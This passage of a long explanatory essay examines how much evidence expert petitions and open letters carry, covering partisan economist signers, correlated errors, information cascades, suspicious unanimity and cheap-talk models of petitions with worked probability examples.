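The total on the Oregon list means little because nobody knows how many people could have signed it. Economists' petitions have a different weakness. The pool of potential signers is fairly small, and many of the same people sign repeatedly, so a reader can often guess which side they will take.

Hedengren, Klein and Milton (2010), in *Economist Petitions*, collected 35 US petitions from 1994 to 2009, with 10,792 signatures from 6,030 people. They judged that 15 of the petitions favoured less government intervention (opposing tariffs, for instance) and 13 favoured more (such as raising the minimum wage). The other seven fitted neither group. Hardly anyone who signed often signed on both sides:

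- The 63 economists who signed at least eight free-market petitions gave those petitions 564 signatures, and gave the interventionist ones five.
- The 102 economists who signed at least four interventionist petitions gave them 461 signatures, and gave the free-market ones 16.
- Of the 589 economists who signed at least three free-market petitions, only one had also signed three interventionist ones.

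Classifying petitions this way takes judgment, and the researchers' own sympathies could have influenced it. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they said they had finished the classification before any of these results appeared. The pattern also concerns heavy signers, and the 63 and the 102 together make up less than 3% of the 6,030.

Beyer and Pühringer (2019), in *Divided we stand?*, grouped texts by how many signatories they shared, without classifying them in advance. They collected 68 policy petitions and nine letters for or against presidential candidates, all from 2008 to 2017, with 14,979 signatures from 6,458 people. After they dropped everyone who had signed only once, which was most people, the 77 texts formed a conservative group of 27, a liberal group (in the American sense) of 37 and a non-partisan group of 13. The split remained when they removed the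 presidential letters. It was wider among people who had signed five or more texts, and widest on fiscal policy, where only four of 41 petitions fell between the two camps.

A few petitions drew people from both sides. The largest, a 2017 letter on the benefits of immigration, had 1,469 signatures, and more than half of its signers had signed nothing else in the collection. A 2009 petition for auctioning carbon permits had 601 signatures and a similar share of such signers. Prominent economists also signed differently from the rest. In *Divided We Stand?*, the later version of the study, Beyer and Pühringer (2022) dropped the presidential letters and looked separately at winners of the Nobel Prize or the John Bates Clark Medal and presidents of the American Economic Association. Of the forty who had signed at least two petitions, thirty belonged to the non-partisan group and five to each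 partisan camp.

Both studies count signatures but have no data on who was invited to sign. Think tanks with known leanings organised many of these petitions, and a think tank probably sends its next petition to the people who signed its last one. Some of the 63 may never have received an interventionist petition, so the missing crossovers may partly reflect which mailing lists people were on.

### Values or evidence

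An official who knows that an economist is one of the 63 can predict the side of any signature with 99% confidence. Another free-market signature from that person carries about 0.01 bits, and an interventionist one carries 6.8. For the 102 on the other side the figures are 0.05 and 4.9 bits. The rare crossovers are therefore worth a look. Wilson (2010), in *A Conflict of Visions*, lists them. All five from the free-market group were for a petition supporting cap-and-trade, a system of tradable pollution permits. The 16 in the other direction included six against marijuana prohibition, four for more immigration and three against protectionism. Carbon permits and immigration are also the subjects on which Beyer and Pühringer found the two camps signing together, which makes it more likely that the overlap is real. (Permits do create a market, so free-market economists may have found that crossing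 easier than most.)

The regular signers' consistency doesn't show that they are only expressing their values. An economist who has concluded from years of research that markets usually outperform governments would sign the same way every time, and so would one who simply dislikes governments. Rose Friedman, an economist whom Beyer and Pühringer quote, was always struck by how well she could predict an economist's factual views from his politics, and could never persuade herself that his politics came from those views.

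Later work has strengthened the evidence for the connection without settling which way it runs. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) matched economists' petitions and campaign donations to the text of their academic articles and trained a program to predict their politics from that text. The program also worked on economists it had not been trained on. Those it classes as liberal tend to report estimates that favour intervention, on the effects of minimum wages for example, and those it classes as conservative tend to report the opposite. They couldn't rule out every other explanation for this pattern. If politics does affect the estimates, an official can't avoid the problem by reading the papers instead of the petitions.

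Someone who signs many statements, whether because of a firm theory or political loyalty, would probably have signed this one even if the evidence had pointed the other way. In either case, the signature has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it gives a policymaker little evidence about the risk.

### What organisers could publish

Organisers could make a count usable by adding a few lines beneath the names:

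- How many people they invited, and how they found them. If the text was also open to the public, they should list those names separately, since nobody can say how many members of the public considered it.
- How many people declined and how many never replied, as two numbers. This deals with Robinson's worry that opponents would count everyone who hadn't answered as being against him. There is no need to name the people who declined.
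- The rule for who could sign, and how somebody checked it.
- Each signer's field and qualifications together. Robinson published totals by field and totals by degree, but, as Whittenberger complained, he never combined them, so nobody could tell how many of his 3,697 earth scientists had PhDs.
- Whatever they sent with the text. Robinson enclosed a review article that he had co-written, which makes a returned card partly a measure of how persuasive the article was.

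Of the thirty experts in the earlier example, seven sign, three decline and twenty don't reply. If the twenty resemble the ten who answered, the ratio is about 30. If all twenty privately judged the risk to be low, it is 1/770,000. That range is very wide, but the official now knows she needs to find out what those twenty think, and telephoning five of them would narrow it a great deal.

Some groups already do most of this. The National Academy of Sciences' *Statement of the Council of the NAS Regarding Global Change Petition* (1998), which disowned Robinson's mailing, listed all 17 members of the council and recorded in footnotes that one had abstained and another had been unable to participate. A small body with a fixed membership can do that easily.

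The US National Center for Science Education (NCSE) found an easier way to judge the size of an open list. Creationist groups had long circulated lists of scientists who doubt evolution, and the center replied with *Project Steve*, a pro-evolution statement that only scientists named Steve, or a variant such as Stephanie or Esteban, may sign. About 1% of Americans have such a name, so each Steve represents about a hundred potential signers. The list reached 1,400 in October 2016, which suggests about 140,000 scientists of every name. *Now That's A Petition* (Zimmer, 2005) reports that the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, had gathered 400 scientists in four years. By the same reasoning, about four of them should be Steves. A first name has nothing to do with anyone's opinion of evolution, so it is a fair way to compare the two lists. But it doesn't show what share of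 the Steves who saw the statement signed it.

Outsiders can sometimes supply details about signers that organisers leave out. A University of Toronto site, *Climate petitions and open letters*, records which climate scientists signed which letters, along with their affiliations and publications. Jim Prall, who was tallying signers in this way, told Scholars and Rogues that he had skipped the Oregon list because it was very long and gave only names.

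### When one name outweighs many

Many readers would object that they don't count signatures. They look for a surprising name, and one person who signs against her own interest or reputation impresses them more than a long list of predictable supporters.

The arithmetic partly supports them. Suppose a petition calls for a higher minimum wage. An economist who usually backs such petitions might sign with probability 0.9 if the research supports the increase and 0.8 if it doesn't, a ratio of about 1.1. One who usually opposes them might sign with probability 0.1 if the research supports it and 0.01 if it doesn't, a ratio of 10. With these invented figures, one unexpected signature is as strong evidence as almost twenty expected ones.

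Daniel Klein, one of the researchers who counted the economists' petitions, argues that judgments economists publish under their own names are a better guide than anonymous surveys, because publishing by name opens them to challenge (quoted in Bet On It's *Wanted*). He has a point about single-author articles, but the 900th signer of a petition risks much less, because critics are unlikely to single her out.

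Readers can also mistake an endorser's eminence for independence. Robinson's packet included a letter from Frederick Seitz, who was a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences but not a climate scientist. Seitz may have looked as though he was sacrificing his reputation by endorsing the petition. But Montagu (1998) recounts in *Corporate disinformation on global warming* that Seitz had attacked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in the Wall Street Journal two years earlier and had ties to two libertarian think tanks, so anyone who knew this would have expected the letter.

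Even when a habitual opponent signs a petition, readers need to know how many opponents were asked. Suppose the minimum-wage organisers approached 100 habitual opponents and one signed. About ten should have signed if the research supported the increase, and about one if it didn't. Exactly one signature is over a thousand times more probable in the second case, so the convert at the top of the organisers' press release is strong evidence against the petition to a reader who knows that the other 99 didn't sign.

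## How many independent opinions a list of names contains

The ten-expert example multiplied the signers' likelihood ratios together. This is valid only if the experts' errors are independent, so even an official who knows exactly whom the organisers asked can't always multiply them.

### The jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting large groups makes the same assumption. Condorcet's jury theorem describes a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half. The votes are also independent, meaning that to someone who already knows the correct answer, one person's vote gives no clue to another's. Under these conditions, the majority in an odd-numbered group becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its probability of being right approaches 1. If each voter is right 60%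 of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

Dietrich and List (2004) point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that voters usually look at the same evidence. Their votes are therefore not independent, even if they never speak to one another. Suppose a defendant is guilty and the first ten jurors all vote to acquit. Anyone who knows he is guilty will conclude that the evidence in court was misleading, and will expect the eleventh juror to acquit him too. In Dietrich and List's model, a very large jury is right only as often as the evidence points the right way. A government therefore can't rely on polling enough people who are slightly better than chance to settle a scientific question.

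If the evidence on some risk points to the right conclusion 80% of the time, then ten thousand signers who have all studied that evidence carefully provide a likelihood ratio of at most 0.8/0.2, or 4. An official who had thought there was a 10% chance that the risk was real would raise that to at most 31%.

### The effective number of opinions

Shared mistakes can also be a matter of degree. Suppose that each of *n* experts estimates the probability of a catastrophe, and that any two experts' errors have the same correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Each error then has a part that everyone shares and a personal part. Averaging the estimates cancels the personal parts but leaves the shared one. If a single estimate has variance σ² (its average squared error), the formula in *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives:

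variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

Independent estimates would have an average with variance σ²/*n*. The effective number of opinions is the number of fully independent opinions that would give an equally accurate average:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The 2023 extinction statement had roughly 350 signers on its first day. If the correlation between their errors is 0.1, the effective number of independent opinions is 350/35.9, or about 10. More signatures could not raise it above 1/ρ, which is 10. If a single expert is typically wrong by 20 percentage points, the average of 350 independent experts would be wrong by about one point. With the correlation, the average would be wrong by 6.4 points, and a million more signers would reduce that only to 6.3.

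| Correlation between errors | Effective number for 10 signers | For 350 signers | Ceiling for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 350 | none |
| 0.02 | 8.5 | 44 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that these ceilings are very low. Recruiting a different kind of signer therefore helps more than adding similar ones. Another 350 people like the first 350 would raise the effective number from 9.7 to 9.9, whereas 350 people whose errors were unrelated to the first group's would double it.

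A correlation of 0.1 doesn't require much copying. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise uses her own judgment. If the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π², so 0.1 corresponds to copying the leader 32% of the time. In the ten-expert example, with a leader who is also right 70% of the time, this much copying lowers the likelihood ratio for seven signatures and three refusals from 30 to about 4, and the official's final probability from 77% to 32%.

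Researchers need questions with known answers to measure ρ, and they have them for AI models that grade other models' output. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine such judges had an average correlation of 0.39 and counted as about 2.2 independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges counted as 3.5 votes, even when they were unanimous. Human experts are probably more varied than language models, but nobody can score a warning about an unprecedented disaster in advance, so the official has to guess ρ.

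The effective number also doesn't determine how often a majority is right. Two models of a very large crowd show this. In both, each member is right 70% of the time and any two votes have a correlation of 0.1. In a model from *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026), everybody copies a single opinion together 10% of the time and votes independently otherwise, so the majority is right about 97% of the time. In Karge's model, each voter separately follows a leader 32% of the time. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right only 48% of the time, so the majority is wrong too. The majority is therefore right just 70% of the time.

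An official who has no idea how the signers' errors are related could choose the rule that gives the best result under the most damaging correlation possible. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, proved that when there are two possible states and two possible actions, this rule uses one source and ignores all the others. The rule is extremely cautious, but the result is a good reason to find out something about ρ.

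### Where the correlation comes from

The most obvious reason signers' opinions are not independent is that they draw on the same data. Signers of the July 2026 letter who misjudged what the Hugging Face break-in implied probably erred in the same direction as their colleagues.

Shared training has a similar effect. People who learned the same methods from the same teachers have the same blind spots, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists similar reasoning and similar evidence among the causes of correlated judgments. The economists who sign petitions in predictable camps may be an example. Sixty-three free-market economists who all learned to distrust tariffs from one tradition provide well under 63 independent opinions on tariffs.

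People also defer to famous researchers who signed first. The organisers of the 2023 pause letter recruited prominent researchers weeks before publication, so everyone who signed later could see those names.

### Information cascades

Even when it is reasonable for each person to defer to others, the resulting list can contain few independent opinions. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a simple model, which is adapted here to signers. People decide one after another whether to sign, and each can see the earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. Everyone starts out thinking that high and low risk are equally likely, and has one private piece of evidence that points the right way 70% of the time.

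1. Ann has nobody to follow, so she signs if her evidence points to high risk. Suppose it does.
2. Bob can work out Ann's evidence from her signature. If his own evidence agrees with hers, he signs. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Carol sees two signatures. Ann's evidence pointed to high risk and Bob's probably did, which together outweigh whatever Carol has. She signs even if her own evidence points to low risk.
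4. Dan knows that Carol would have signed in any case, so her signature tells him nothing and he is in the position she was in. He signs, and so does everyone after him.

From Carol onwards, the signers are in an information cascade, in which people act the same way whatever their private evidence is. If Ann and Bob had made different choices, Carol would have been in the same position as Ann, and the process would have restarted. But with evidence of this quality, the first two people act alike 79% of the time. By Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula, the eventual cascade settles on the correct choice about 75% of the time, only slightly more often than the 70% Ann would manage alone. A list of 350 names that began with Ann and Bob has a likelihood ratio of about 3. It raises the official's probability from 10% to 25%, whereas Ann's name alone would have raised it to 21%.

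This gets worse if Ann, the first signer, has even slightly more reliable evidence than everyone else. When she and Bob disagree, he then follows her instead of tossing a coin. Everyone else follows her too, so the list contains only one opinion. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, apparently to avoid this problem.

Real signers are less uniform than this. They begin with different views, and some sign because they have thought about the subject for decades. Still, one of the experiments that Bikhchandani and colleagues review suggests that early choices can matter a lot. Researchers ran several separate copies of an online music market in which people could see what others had downloaded, and the song rankings in the different copies had little in common.

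In the model, the remedy is to let people see one another's evidence and not just their choices. The group then almost certainly settles on the right answer eventually. Signers who publish their reasons, as seventy signers of *Pacing the Frontier* did on the first day, therefore give the official more information than their names alone would. Organisers can also help by collecting the first few hundred signatures before anyone sees the list.

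### Agreement after discussion

Experts talk to each other all the time, and it would be odd to trust them less for it. Philosophers disagree about how much evidence expert agreement provides when the experts have influenced one another.

In a 2001 article on how laypeople should choose between experts, Alvin Goldman considered a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. A follower would repeat the guru's opinion whether it was true or false, so once the official knows the guru's view, each follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even a thousand followers add no further evidence.

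David Coady objected that someone who can't judge a claim may still be good at judging people, and an example with invented figures shows that he has a point. Suppose the official thinks a famous signer is equally likely to be an excellent judge, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right 50% of the time. The signature then has a ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.3. A colleague who knows the field would follow an excellent judge with probability 0.8 and a poor one with probability 0.2. When she signs too, the official's probability that the first signer is excellent rises to 80%, and the ratio for the two signatures together becomes 0.82/0.18, or 4.6. She has doubled the strength of the evidence without looking at the risk herself. More followers like her can push the ratio towards 9, the ratio for a signer known to be excellent, but no further.

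Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that an expert who changes her mind because a colleague shows her a flaw in her reasoning is still thinking for herself, while one who simply takes his word for it is not. Thinking for herself in this sense doesn't require her to irrationally ignore equally capable colleagues, because she can privately believe one thing, all things considered, and report another as her expert opinion. A doctor giving a second opinion does this when she sets aside the first doctor's diagnosis and works from the symptoms and test results. Readers of a consensus statement can't tell from a signature whether it expresses the signer's overall belief or the opinion she reached on her own.

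Dellsén also gives a proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is better evidence. He compares two groups whose individual members are equally likely to accept a hypothesis, and assumes that both groups are equally likely to agree on it when it is true. The less autonomous group agrees more often overall, so its extra agreements must come when the hypothesis is false.

The argument depends mostly on its assumption about true hypotheses. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and the autonomous group agrees on it 30% of the time if it is true and 10% if it is false. Their agreement makes it 75% probable. Now suppose the other group agrees more often. If all the extra agreement comes when the hypothesis is false, so that the figures are 30% and 20%, their agreement makes it only 60% probable. If it all comes when the hypothesis is true, so that the figures are 50% and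 10%, their agreement makes it 83% probable. The second case could easily arise when one expert supplies an argument that another was missing. Dellsén partly allows for this by showing that the autonomous group's agreement is still stronger evidence if the groups differ more in how dependent they are than in how often they agree on the truth.

Discussion also changes what a reader can learn from the count. Suppose three experts each hold a separate piece of evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. If they decide separately and all three sign, the ratio is 12.7, and if only two sign it is 2.3. If they first pool their evidence and then all follow the majority of it, either all three sign or none do, and three signatures have a ratio of 3.6. The official should count a text that the signers worked out together as one well-informed opinion, however many people signed it. That opinion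 may be better than any of them would have reached alone.

### When everyone agrees

Unanimity can weaken a case. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this for police line-ups. In its example, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. One line-up in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and then each witness picks him with probability 0.9 whether or not he is guilty. Before any witness is asked, the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. If every witness identifies him, the probability of guilt is about 94% with three witnesses but only 59% with ten. Ten witnesses this unreliable would be expected to disagree if the line-up were fair, so their agreement most likely means that it was biased.

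The same thing can happen with the ten experts. Suppose there is a 5% chance that something other than the risk, such as pressure from an employer, influences all ten and makes each sign with probability 0.95. Otherwise they behave as before, and each is right 70% of the time.

| Signatures out of ten | Likelihood ratio, no hidden bias | Likelihood ratio, 5% chance of hidden bias | Official's probability with possible bias, from 10% |
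|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30 | 28 | 76% |
| 10 | 4,784 | 1.9 | 17% |

Three refusals help the official a great deal, because they make it very unlikely that the experts were pressured to sign. Gunn and colleagues find the same idea in Jewish law, under which a defendant in a capital case went free if the Sanhedrin's 23 judges condemned him unanimously.

The result depends on experts often being wrong. If each were right 98% of the time, they would normally agree, and the ratio would be 27 for ten signatures and 2.5 for seven. So astronomers' unanimity is no reason to doubt that the Earth is round. Unanimity is suspicious on hard, disputed questions, which include most of the risks that people write open letters about.

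Unanimous mistakes are far more common when advisers' errors are correlated. If fourteen advisers were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, they would all be wrong together on about one question in twenty million. In the simulations of *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), that rate rose to one in 2,000 when the advisers' underlying tendencies to err had a correlation of 0.2, and to one in 66 when the correlation was 0.5.

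Some disagreement can therefore be reassuring. In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén argues that a consensus with some dissenters is often better evidence for a layperson than unanimity, and discusses the roughly 3% of climate scientists who do not endorse human-caused warming. The comments beside *Pacing the Frontier* are similarly reassuring, because signers who contradict each other about how fast AI should go are plainly not all repeating one person's opinion.

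### Whether readers notice

In one study, more than 80% of the blogs denying climate change relied on a single person, who claimed to be an expert on polar bears but had never done relevant research. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) cites this case and reports five experiments, each with 240 American adults, that tested whether readers are misled by such repetition.

In the first experiment, participants read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, and another read four that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one pessimistic article. A third group read one article on each side. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that the economy would keep improving. Compared with the third group, citing four experts raised agreement by 15 points, and citing one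 expert four times raised it by 13. Most participants could correctly pick out the experts from a list afterwards, so they hadn't simply missed the repetition.

The later experiments varied the materials or the instructions:

| What participants read | Rise from four separate sources | Rise from one source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
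| Student essays on a Swedish tax plan | 12 | 11 |
| The Japan articles, naming the sources before rating | 14 | 11 |
| The Japan articles, only people who had said separate sources were more believable | 20 | 14 |
| Reports of a bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

Readers discounted repetition heavily when judging whether somebody had seen a bear, but hardly at all on economic questions, even when they had just said that separate sources deserve more trust. The fourth row is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares only about 40 people per group, so the six-point gap could be real even though it isn't statistically significant. In the third experiment, participants did partly discount the repeated source once the researchers removed the highest and lowest fifths of ratings, and a repeat of the experiment gave the same result.

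Yousif and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have been reasoning well. Four journalists who all cite the same economist may each have checked that she is worth citing, and students may have chosen the most persuasive source. Coady makes the same argument, and it justifies part of the 13 points but probably far from all of them. In the famous-signer example, followers could raise one expert's ratio from 2.3 to 9 at most, whereas four separate experts of the same uncertain quality would start at about 30.

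Another possibility is that participants did not realise the four experts were independent, since economists might all use the same figures. Saoirse Connor Desai and her colleagues tested this idea in a follow-up to the 2019 study, which Open Forum describes in *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”*. The illusion appeared when it was unclear whether the sources had relied on separate data. When the researchers made it obvious that the data were separate, people gave more weight to the independent sources.

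Most signers cite nothing, so readers of a signed statement know even less about its sources than these participants, who could see the source of every article in blue underlined text. An official who wanted to estimate ρ could ask a dozen signers what had convinced them and count the different answers.

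## When signers want to influence the decision

Signers who learned from the same teachers and read the same papers may still be sincere. Others want a particular decision and would sign a text that supports it whatever they thought of the risk.

Go back to the ten experts, whose judgments are independent and right 70% of the time, and assume that all ten considered the text. Each of them now has a 50% chance of being an automatic signer, who wants regulation anyway and signs regardless. The rest sign only if they judge the risk to be high. The official knows all this but can't tell who is who. The probability that a given expert signs becomes:

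if the risk is high: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85

if the risk is low: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65

A signature has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.65, or 1.31, down from 2.33. A refusal has a ratio of 0.15/0.35, or 0.43, exactly as before, because only sincere experts ever refuse. Seven signatures and three refusals give:

likelihood ratio = (0.85/0.65)⁷ × (0.15/0.35)³ ≈ 6.54 × 0.079 ≈ 0.51

The list that raised the official's estimate from 10% to 77% now lowers it to 5%. With this many automatic signers, she should expect 8.5 signatures if the risk is high and 6.5 if it is low, and seven is closer to 6.5.

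| Signatures out of ten | Likelihood ratio, all sincere | Likelihood ratio, half automatic | Official's probability with half automatic, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30 | 0.51 | 5% |
| 8 | 161 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 9 | 879 | 4.8 | 35% |
| 10 | 4,784 | 15 | 62% |

A policymaker who doesn't know how many experts sign automatically may not know whether the list is evidence of high or low risk. Seven signatures out of ten are evidence of high risk if fewer than about 38% of the experts sign automatically, and of low risk if more do. She does better if she can identify the automatic signers, for instance by their record of signing on one side, as with the economists, and count only the other signatures.

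### Why free signatures can carry no information

Automatic signers don't think about what the official will do with the count. Battaglini (2017), in *Public Protests and Policy Making*, studied signers who do. In his theory, citizens hold scattered private information about which policy is best, and a petition is their way of passing it to a policymaker. Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini (2020), in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, built a version small enough to play in a laboratory:

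1. A policymaker chooses between keeping a policy and changing it. Everyone agrees that the change is right in one state of the world and wrong in the other, but nobody knows which state holds.
2. They disagree about how sure one has to be. With one set of payoffs, the policymaker does best to change policy only if she is at least 77% sure that the change is right, while the citizens want it at anything above 13%.
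3. Each citizen privately receives a clue, which is right 60% of the time.
4. Each citizen decides whether to sign. Signing is free.
5. The policymaker sees the number of signatures and chooses.

A petition can be uninformative when signers want to influence the decision, because citizens with unfavourable clues may sign too. Suppose only those with favourable clues were expected to sign, and consider a citizen whose clue was unfavourable. Her signature matters only if it brings the total up to the number that changes the policymaker's mind. In that case the count, including her name, has made the policymaker at least 77% sure, which is odds of 10 to 3. She knows that her own name doesn't reflect a favourable clue, and removing it from the count divides the odds by at most 1.5 (that is, 0.6/0.4). Adding her unfavourable clue divides them by 1.5 again, leaving odds of at least about 1.5 to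 1, or 60%. This is far above her 13% threshold, so she signs. Everyone else with an unfavourable clue reasons in the same way, so the petition attracts as many names in one state as in the other, and the policymaker is right to ignore it.

This result depends on the quality of the clues and the gap between the two thresholds, not on the number of citizens, so a million of them would do no better than ten. If a clue is right with probability *r*, the policymaker learns nothing when her required odds are more than (*r*/(1 − *r*))² times the citizens' required odds. For experts who are right 70% of the time, that limit is 5.4. An official who would act at 50% and signers who want action at 10% are a factor of 9 apart in odds, so she would learn nothing from the experts' signatures.

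When signers have weak clues, even a small disagreement with the official can keep a petition from conveying what they know. Signers who are right 55% of the time have a limit of 1.49, and they exceed it if they want action at a probability of 40% and the official wants 50%. Battaglini shows more generally that sufficiently imprecise information can't be conveyed, however many people hold it, even if the conflict is small. When the clues are precise enough for the size of the conflict, a petition reveals the truth almost perfectly as the number of signers grows.

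Economists call free, non-binding messages like these cheap talk. The difficulty arises partly because the policymaker can't commit in advance to changing the policy at a certain number of signatures. If she could, the petition would work like an election, and Condorcet's optimistic conclusion about large groups would generally hold again.

### The jar experiments

Battaglini and colleagues tested the theory on 177 people in a laboratory at New York University and 721 online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A computer secretly chose one of two jars. The Silver Jar held 60 silver balls and 40 gold ones, and the Gold Jar held the reverse. Participants playing citizens each saw the colour of one ball from that jar and could send the message "Do not choose the Silver Jar". Those playing policymakers saw how many messages had arrived, then chose a jar. The high-conflict games used the 77% and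 13% thresholds above, and the low-conflict games used 52% and 45%.

The theory predicts that under high conflict, messages will be unrelated to the balls players draw. The players were more honest than that, as people usually are in cheap-talk experiments. Players who drew gold sent the message at least 75% of the time under either set of payoffs. Those who drew silver sent it 12–15% of the time under low conflict and 35–40% under high conflict.

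In the laboratory games, one message had a likelihood ratio of about 1.33 in favour of the Gold Jar under low conflict and 1.18 under high conflict. These ratios equal 0.41 and 0.24 bits, compared with 0.58 bits for a perfectly honest message. Moving from low to high conflict removed about 40% of the information, when in theory it should have removed all of it.

The policymakers responded less to messages under high conflict, both in the laboratory and online. The researchers also compared the policymakers' choices with those of a policymaker who could see every ball. By that measure, high conflict made choices significantly worse online. Choices were also worse under high conflict in the laboratory, but that difference could easily have been chance. The policymakers chose no better with fifty citizens than with five.

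In other games, the citizens saw the balls drawn by everyone in their group of five before deciding. A large group that has mostly drawn silver has much more evidence than any one member, and may want the Silver Jar even when its messages would tip the decision. Under high conflict, messages did reflect the group's balls more closely. Policymakers became more responsive to them in the laboratory but hardly at all online, while their choices improved significantly only online. So there is strong evidence that sharing makes citizens' messages more honest, but mixed evidence that policymakers decide better as a result.

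The experiment made sharing easy because players saw each other's balls automatically, couldn't lie about them, and wanted the same outcome as the rest of their group. Real colleagues choose what to tell each other. Battaglini and colleagues acknowledge that pooling also has a drawback, since a group that acts together gives the policymaker one opinion instead of five. An official reading a letter from a close-knit research community might therefore get fewer opinions, but more honest ones.

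### When signing costs something

Signing often takes a little time and may annoy an employer, though some people enjoy it. *Information Aggregation in Large Protests* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2024) adds these drawbacks and benefits to Battaglini's model and applies it to protests, petitions, polls and nonbinding shareholder votes. The paper also adds activists, who take part in unpredictable numbers whatever the facts are.

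The jar game shows why charging for messages can make them more informative. Under high conflict, tipping the decision towards gold is worth about $15 to a citizen who drew gold and about $11 to one who drew silver, by the calculation in the tipping case above. If sending a message is free, both send it. If there is a charge, each citizen compares it with her gain multiplied by the small chance that her message tips the decision. Some charges are low enough for the citizen who drew gold but too high for the one who drew silver, so only the first sends a message.

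In Ekmekci and Lauermann's model, the cost of taking part varies from person to person. People with high costs never take part, and people with low or negative costs always do. Only those in between decide based on their information, so only they make turnout differ between the two states. How much the policymaker can learn depends on how large that difference is relative to the random variation in the number of activists.

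In the model, caring more about the outcome can make signers less credible, because people with very high stakes will sign whatever their clue was. Participation can also collapse. If turnout is too noisy to sway the policymaker, informed people have little reason to join, which makes turnout noisier still. A small increase in noise can therefore end all communication. Politicians who dismiss protesters as paid or idle may be exploiting this effect.

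Activists who turn up whatever the facts can also draw informed people into a protest, as an example in *Informal Elections with Dispersed Information* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2019) shows. The citizens know for certain whether a change is right, and the burden of taking part is 1% of what the right decision is worth to each of them. With no activists, about five informed citizens on average turn up when the change is right and none when it is wrong, so a single protester is enough to show that it is right. With about 100 activists who always come, about 42 informed citizens join them when the change is right. The policymaker acts only if at least 124 people turn up, which happens about 94% of the time when the change is right and 1% of the time when it is wrong. She can still learn a lot from a crowd made up mostly of people who would have come anyway, provided she knows roughly how many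 of them there are.

Their model also makes the absence of a counter-petition less meaningful. When taking part is burdensome, often only one side organises. They mention that people commonly protest against new roads and airports but rarely in favour of them. An official who receives a warning about a risk and no opposing letter therefore shouldn't conclude that few experts disagree.

Shareholder votes on executive pay, which don't bind the board, raise the same issue. Some people want to require institutional investors to vote. If voting were compulsory, it would effectively require no sacrifice, and a biased board might learn nothing from the result.

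Some governments commit to responding when a petition reaches a given number of signatures. Ginzburg (2019), in *Slacktivism*, cites the UK Parliament's website, where a petition with 100,000 signatures is considered for debate. In his model, citizens all want the petition to succeed but have only vague information about whether the legislature would ever accept it, and signing takes very little effort. In the published version, Ginzburg (2023) shows that a petition that can bring change comfortably exceeds the quota. When citizens are poorly informed, a petition that the legislature would never accept also passes the quota, because nearly as many people sign it.

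Suppose the quota is 10% of the population, and 14% sign a petition that has a chance while 12% sign one that has none. Both reach the quota, so reaching it has a likelihood ratio of 1. The exact total would distinguish the two cases only for someone who already knew to expect 14% and 12%.

### Academics and employees

An academic usually pays nothing to sign and makes no money from the decision, but may still disagree with the official about how much risk justifies action, which is the conflict in Battaglini's model. If a signer wants action at a 1% risk, as one signer of the pause letter did, and the official only at 20%, the odds at which they would act differ by a factor of about 25. The official would then learn nothing from the signatures unless such signers were right more than 83% of the time.

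Few professors calculate like this. The jar players passed on about 60% as much information under high conflict as under low, and they were strangers with a few dollars at stake. Battaglini and colleagues point out that a person who is overconfident enough will follow her own clue, so an overconfident expert may be more informative than a modest one who considers what others know. Academics also have reputations, so someone who expects to issue another warning in ten years has a reason to be honest in this one.

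Employees can lose more by signing than other signers can. In November 2019, according to a report that Battaglini and colleagues cite, Google suspended two employees for sharing information on the company's web forum. Both had been involved in a walkout the year before. An employee who risks suspension to warn of a danger probably believes the danger is real. Most signers of the July 2026 letter faced a smaller risk, because they worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, which had endorsed the text. The anonymous signers avoided most of the risk, so their signatures are weaker evidence that they believed the warning.

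For a signature to be evidence of risk, signing has to harm people who judge the risk to be low more than it harms others, or deter them more. A researcher who has already accepted a job elsewhere loses little by criticising her old employer, and an employee who dislikes her company for other reasons may be happy to accept the consequences. That employee can lose a great deal by signing, and the official can still learn nothing about the risk from her signature.

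### Two readings of the industry's warnings

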